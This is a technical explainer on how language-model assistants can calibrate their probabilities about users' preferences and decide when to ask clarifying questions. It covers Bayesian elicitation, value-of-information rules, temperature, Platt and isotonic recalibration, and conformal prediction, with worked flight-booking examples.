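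The Bayesian model updates on the user's answer using the softmax formula, which allows for imperfect choices. The formula never gives a choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so one odd choice cannot permanently rule out the user's true weights.

The researchers tested OPEN and several alternatives on real people, with 39 to 48 participants for each version. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The score measured how much predictions of those choices improved, with more credit for early improvement. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the Bayesian model predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did. The Bayesian model's predictions also improved more with OPEN's comparisons than with comparisons that GPT-4 made up.

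When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons. People can say more in a sentence than by choosing between two options, but OPEN's Bayesian model cannot use free-text answers. The complete OPEN system still did best, so Bayesian updating helped more than the extra information in free text. One participant in the open-ended condition complained that the chatbot ignored parts of the input "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

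Participants' own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly compared with the weights OPEN had learned, so an assistant may learn more from a well-chosen comparison than from asking users what matters most to them. The study measured accuracy but not calibration, so it does not show whether OPEN's probabilities would have been good enough to decide when to stop asking.

### Graded likelihoods in BED-LLM

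BED-LLM gives the whole task back to the language model but avoids all-or-nothing likelihoods when it chooses questions. The model generates varied hypotheses, and the program removes those that conflict with earlier answers and gives the rest equal probability. The program then calculates each question's expected information gain from the model's probability for each possible answer under each hypothesis.

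Choudhury and colleagues tested this on 20 Questions, in which a player identifies something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting across six models. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
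| Most even split, all-or-nothing answers | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM with GPT-4o's unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row is the most relevant to calibration. Without the filter, GPT-4o kept proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out and became overconfident too early. On animals and things, using these probabilities to choose questions by information gain worked worse than prompting the model directly. A sophisticated rule for asking can therefore make results worse if its probabilities are bad enough.

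BED-LLM can still wrongly assign zero probability to a true hypothesis, because its filter rejects any hypothesis that makes an observed answer too improbable. A lenient threshold tolerates some mistakes but keeps more false hypotheses. The method also works best with access to token probabilities, which limits its use with the newest commercial models.

The gains were smaller for learning film preferences. BED-LLM asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions each and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, most clearly when a model from a different family played the user. Taste in films is harder to define than an animal, and two people with the same taste may answer a question differently.

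### When a question is worth its cost

In 20 Questions, asking has no penalty until the questions run out. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation from the flight example to language models. The model states a probability for each possibility, predicts the user's answers to a set of candidate questions and restates its probabilities after each imagined answer. A program then asks the question with the highest expected gain in utility, but only if that gain exceeds the loss from asking.

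They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, shopping and an extended version of Qiu and colleagues' flight task. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even when each alternative used the setting that turned out to work best. The table gives Gemini's average scores on a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis.

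| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The best confidence threshold falls as the penalty for asking rises, so a threshold set for one penalty will work poorly at others. The last row also shows a problem with the new rule. An agent that asks only when it expects a net gain should, on average, do at least as well as one that never asks. The negative score suggests that Gemini overestimated how much the answers would help.

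Dong and colleagues also found that each model's top guess was reasonably well calibrated on animals and less well calibrated on diagnoses. They plotted calibration for the flight task too, but did not discuss the result. Such checks on a model's stated probabilities about latent preferences are rare.

Asking first is less valuable when a mistake can be undone with little loss. If the user could cancel the ticket at a loss of only 2, booking would be worth 12p − 2 and would be better than asking at any probability above 50%. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and being corrected. When simulated users could correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total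 than the other methods did with the same small Llama model.

In cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. That compares with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and REVOIR asked only about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than a policy of always asking, so asking more questions does not guarantee a better result.

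Without such a method, models often ask too little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low, apparently because it spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made models ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. They instead train the model with one reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous and another for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more probable.

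The cost of a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents with several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task leaves less time for the others. The agent can instead search for the missing information itself, although each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If the user were busy and a question cost 3 instead of 1, the flight assistant should ask only when the probability is between 30% and 90%. Stating 97% when the true probability is 80% would then cost 3 instead of 5, because asking would have saved less.

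## Correcting the probabilities or making the decision rule tolerate them

If an assistant states 85% when the true probability is 70%, it books a ticket when it should have done nothing. If it states 97% when the true probability is 80%, it books a ticket when it should have asked the user first. Developers can correct the probabilities or choose a decision rule that allows for errors in them.

### Temperature, sigmoid and isotonic regression

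To recalibrate a model's probabilities, developers need labelled cases, in which they know both the probability the model stated and what the user wanted. They use these cases to fit a function that maps each stated probability to a better one.

Temperature scaling uses the simplest function. It divides the log-odds of every stated probability by the same number T:

corrected log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

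A probability of 97% has log-odds of 3.48. Dividing by T = 2.5 gives 1.39, or 80%. The same correction lowers 85% to 67%. At 80%, the assistant now asks instead of booking, because booking beats asking only from 96.7%. At 67%, it no longer books, because the threshold is 75%.

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50% but never across it. If the model states 40% for users of whom 70% want the fare, temperature scaling gives 46%. Platt scaling, a sigmoid with two parameters, can do better because it also adds a constant:

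corrected log-odds = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The constant b moves all the probabilities in one direction. This corrects a model that ranks users well but overestimates or underestimates how common a preference is, as GPT-4o mini did in many of the datasets Ren and colleagues tested.

Isotonic regression merges neighbouring groups of labelled users as CORP does, and gives each group its observed frequency as the corrected probability, without using a formula of this kind.

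The table shows all three methods applied to the flight example, assuming the three groups are equally large and the developers have enough labelled users to know the true frequencies.

| Stated | True | Temperature (T = 2.5) | Sigmoid (a = 0.13, b = 0.82) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| 85% | 70% | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| 40% | 70% | 46% | 68% | 70% |

Temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 50%, which is a serious limitation in small models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, no temperature can bring its ECE below 50% minus its accuracy. In eight of the 22 combinations of eleven open models and two question sets, the best temperature ran into this limit. For Gemma 3 1B on science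 questions, the ECE was 0.69 before correction, 0.26 after temperature scaling and 0.03 after Platt scaling.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a verbalised probability of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite and dividing infinity by 2.5 changes nothing. Developers usually replace 100% with a slightly lower number first, but the corrected probability depends on which number they choose. With T = 2.5, 99.9% becomes 94% and 99% becomes 86%. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it assigns the frequency observed among users for whom the model's stated probability was 100%.

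### How many labelled users each method needs

Recalibration methods that fit fewer parameters need fewer labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested this on Laya, a model that returns a probability for each option in a list. The test used 1,065 synthetic items, such as support tickets, grouped by type of question and number of options. Temperature scaling was close to its best performance with 10 labelled items per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to do comparably well, and isotonic regression needed about 80.

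Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs far more data to perform as well. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared the two methods on nine kinds of older classifier. Platt scaling had the lower squared error with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 labelled cases, and isotonic regression was as good or better from 1,000 upwards. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also gives a figure of about 1,000 (*Probability calibration*). For language models answering mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples reduced the error substantially, although some question sets needed more.

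These numbers are enough to remove a large error, but not to place a probability precisely near a threshold. For example, the exaggerated calendar forecaster gives 95% for users of whom 75% want the fare. If an unwanted ticket loses 40, the threshold is 80%. When developers replace the 95% with the frequency among 64 labelled users, the new figure will still be above 80% in about 16% of samples, and in those cases the assistant will go on booking for the whole group.

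### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a never change which of two users has the higher probability, so the AUC stays the same. Shen draws the stronger conclusion that if an assistant can select a group of users by applying a threshold to the corrected probabilities, it can select the same group by applying some other threshold to the original ones. Isotonic regression can lose distinctions because it can give the same corrected probability to users whose original ones differed. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to five.

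This holds only when the same correction applies to everyone. If the model's 85% for business travellers should be 67%, while its 80% for families is correct, separate corrections will put the families first. A single correction can also make calibration worse. In Khan and Misri's test, Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, giving an overall ECE of 0.073. Using one temperature for all the questions raised it to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each group cut the groups' average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073.

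Users of a real service may fall into many groups with few labels in each. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) proposes training a second model on many artificial mixtures of labelled subjects, so that it learns how the correction depends on the mixture. The second model can then predict a correction for a new group from a few unlabelled examples. The method still needs labelled data from related groups, and the paper's examples were academic subjects such as abstract algebra and virology.

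### Corrections that fail on other users

A recalibration function describes the errors a model made on a particular population. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. The first leaves a stated 95% almost unchanged, and the second lowers it to 58%. Khan and Misri tried separate temperatures on 33 versions of Laya. The correction reduced the error in 31 of them when the test items came from the same sets as the labelled items, but in only 21 when the test items came from a set that wasn't used to fit the correction.

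A change in how common a preference is can cause this by itself. Suppose developers fit a correction on users of whom 60% want the non-refundable fare, then use it at a travel desk where 40% do. Even if the evidence means the same thing in both places, the correct odds at the desk are only (0.4/0.6) / (0.6/0.4) = 4/9 of the odds the correction gives. A corrected probability of 80% should therefore be 64%, which is below the threshold for booking.

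Simulated users make this worse, because the experimenter chooses their preferences. Only 40% of the simulated users in the flight task prefer low fares. If a model gives each of them a 90% probability of preferring low fares, recalibration lowers that to 40%, even though 90% was probably closer for real travellers.

Labels from real behaviour have their own bias. Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, points out that a user who never chose an item may not have disliked it, since she may never have seen it. If seeing an item and liking it are independent,

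P(chosen) = P(seen) × P(liked)

Suppose 60% of users would like a fare but only half of them see it. Then 30% choose it, and a correction fitted on choices gives 30%. Kweon corrects for this by dividing each recorded choice by the probability that the user saw the item, which gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. The result is unbiased only if that probability is right, and Kweon had to estimate it from each item's popularity. A booking assistant usually has a record of which fares it showed, which makes the probability easier to get right.

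### Training models to state better numbers

Recalibration leaves the model alone. Developers can also train the model to state better probabilities by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, which is a truthful score such as the Brier score. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, a model that states p when the true probability is q earns on average

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

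When the true probability q is 0.7, a model that states 70% receives an average reward of 0.79, and one that states 95% receives 0.73. If the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, both models would receive the same average reward.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for training Qwen2.5 7B to state the probability that its answer to a trivia question was wrong. The model received the question and the answer it had already given, and reasoned about its uncertainty before stating the probability. One reward was a Brier reward of the kind Damani and colleagues had used in 2025. For their own reward, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning and used Platt scaling to convert the difference into a probability of error. The model earned more the closer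 its stated probability came to that target. The researchers also tested the trained models on school mathematics, which was not part of the training.

| Training | ECE, trivia | AUC, trivia | ECE, mathematics | AUC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated targets | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The Brier reward improved the ranking on both subjects, but on mathematics it made the probabilities worse than without training. A proper scoring rule rewards calibration on the training cases but does not guarantee it on other cases.

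Neither subject involves facts about a user. The Brier reward would be easy to adapt, since developers could score the probability that a user wants a fare against what she chose. The calibrated targets are more doubtful, because they would be the same for a user whose probability of "yes" is 5% and one whose probability is 33% if the model always answers "no" and its samples therefore never disagree. Bayesian teaching trains models on users' preferences, but it rewards them for imitating an ideal assistant's recommendation rather than for stating a probability.

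### Moving the threshold

Sometimes developers know roughly how large a model's errors are but not their direction. Rothblum and Yona study this situation in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, given only that no stated probability is off by more than α. Their regret compares the assistant's threshold with the best fixed threshold anyone could have picked afterwards. For a usual threshold t above one half and an α below one half, the answer is

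- t, if α is at most 1 − t
- 2t − (1 − α), or 1 if that is lower, if α is larger

The flight threshold therefore stays at 75% if errors are at most 25 points, but rises to 80% if they can reach 30. With errors of up to 30 points, the true probability for a user just above 75% could be as low as 45%, and booking would then lose 40 × 0.30 = 12. For a user just below 75%, the true probability cannot exceed 100%, so doing nothing forgoes at most 40 × 0.25 = 10. Raising the threshold to 80% makes both worst-case losses 10.

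This rule would not have prevented the mistaken booking at a stated 85%, where the error was 15 points. The rule treats overestimates and underestimates as equally possible, and in the middle of the scale they are equally harmful. Developers who know that a model is overconfident have information the rule doesn't use, so they should recalibrate its probabilities.

The rule matters more when the threshold is extreme. Compared with asking, booking gains 1 if the user wants the fare and loses 29 if she does not, so the threshold is 96.7%. If no probability is off by more than 5 points, the assistant should require 98.3%. If the developers know only a bound on the ECE, the formula for high thresholds changes to α × t / (1 − t), again with a maximum of 1. An ECE of up to 0.05 then gives a threshold of 1, so the assistant should always ask.

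Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on a model that predicts deaths after head injuries. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better to ignore it. Assuming an ECE of up to 0.2 removed this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming that much error reduced utility, so the method needs a realistic bound on the error, which developers can hardly get without labelled data about their users.

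### When only some averages are right

A forecast can also come with a guarantee about certain averages instead of a limit on the size of its errors. Kiyani and colleagues work out which decision rule then has the highest worst-case expected utility. If the guarantee is weaker than decision calibration, that rule is more cautious than simply trusting the forecast.

Suppose that recalibration has made the average correct within each of ten bins, and that users with stated probabilities between 70% and 80% average 74%. The rule is to treat each of them as having a probability of 74%. The assistant does not book even for a user at 79%, because recalibration guarantees only the bin's average, and everyone in the bin might have the same chance of wanting the fare. If the developers have corrected only the overall average, to 60%, the assistant ignores the individual forecasts for the same reason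 and books for nobody.

The guarantee assumes that the averages are exactly right for the users the assistant will serve, and that the assistant maximises expected utility over a finite list of actions. A test with a different partial promise used demand forecasts to set the capacity of a bicycle rental service. Under ordinary conditions, the cautious rule had only slightly lower average utility than trusting the forecasts, 0.463 against 0.474. When the researchers changed the outcomes in the way most harmful to trusting the forecasts, the cautious rule scored 0.412 against 0.393.

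### Asking when several user types remain

Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of possibilities. For example, the possible purposes of a user's trip might be business, a holiday or a family emergency, and the developers might accept a set that leaves out the true purpose for 10% of users.

1. They take 99 labelled users and look up the probability the model gave to each one's true type of trip.
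2. They find the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 12%.
3. For a new user, the assistant keeps every type with a probability of at least 12%.

If the model gives a user 91% for business, 6% for a holiday and 3% for an emergency, only business remains and the assistant acts on it. If it gives 55%, 35% and 10%, two types remain and the assistant asks which is right. (An empty set is also a reason to ask.)

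The set contains the true type with at least 90% probability, even if the model is badly calibrated. A poor model produces larger sets and therefore more questions. The guarantee assumes only that the new user and the labelled users are exchangeable, which stops being true if the service moves to a new population.

However, the guarantee is an average over all users, and the assistant acts without asking only when a user's set has a single member. Suppose 60 users in 100 have such a set, and the other 40 have sets with all three types, which always include the right one. All ten permitted errors could then fall among the 60, and the assistant would be wrong in 17% of the cases where it acts without asking. The 10% error rate is also unrelated to the payoffs unless the developers choose it with them in mind.

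Shen offers a guarantee for the cases where the assistant acts. Developers fix a threshold, count the errors among labelled cases above it and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. This assumes that future cases are independent draws from the same population. If developers compare several thresholds, they need a stricter limit for each.

For the flight, booking is better than doing nothing if fewer than 25% of the tickets are unwanted. Confirming this takes at least 11 labelled users above the threshold, all of whom wanted the fare. Booking is better than asking only if fewer than 3.3% are unwanted, and confirming that takes at least 89 such users if all of them wanted the fare, or 141 if one did not. Shen had 200 labelled questions per task. Three of the 22 combinations of model and task passed with a permitted error rate of 20%, and none passed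 with 10%.

### Whether discrimination matters more than calibration

Recalibration cannot improve a ranking, so some would choose the model with the best discrimination and recalibrate its probabilities afterwards. The census results support this, because large language models ranked people by income better than a logistic regression did, and much of the error in their probabilities was of a kind that Platt scaling can fix. Recalibration is not enough when discrimination is poor. In Shen's results, Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.05 after recalibration, but its AUC was 0.51, so its confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

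Recalibrating predictions of people's intentions has a similar limit. In *When to Act* (2026), a study for assistive robots, isotonic regression cut the ECE of the top prediction to 0.039, a tenth of what it had been, but the predictions were still right only about 40% of the time.

Developers may not need probabilities if they can tune thresholds directly. Khan and Misri wanted Laya to answer only when its error rate would be about 10%. With one threshold for all questions, it could answer 7% of them before recalibration and 46% after. With a separate threshold for each group and no recalibration, it could answer 45%.

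That works for one set of payoffs, but users of a booking service differ in how much an unwanted ticket costs them. The threshold may be 50% for someone whose employer pays and 90% for someone else. The assistant can calculate each user's threshold from their payoffs if its probabilities are calibrated. If it has only a ranking, the developers have to use labelled users to find the right cut-off for each ratio of gain to loss.

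Labels are also much harder to get for preferences than for trivia. At 20 labels per group, Platt scaling for 50 groups takes 1,000 users who have revealed what they want. For an attribute with reliable records, such as an age that users can prove with a document, it is sensible to choose the model by its discrimination and recalibrate it later. If few users have ever stated a preference, developers may never be able to recalibrate, so a model with a slightly lower AUC and better probabilities is the safer choice. A separate Bayesian model of the user has the same problem, because developers have to check its probabilities against the same scarce labels.

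An assistant that asks questions collects labels as it works, but mostly from users it was unsure about. To find out whether it is right only 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 97%, it must sometimes ask when it would otherwise have booked. If it asks before one in 20 of these bookings, chosen at random, the questions add at most 0.05 per booking to its average loss. It would then need about 1,780 bookings to collect the 89 answers that would confirm it can safely stop asking.
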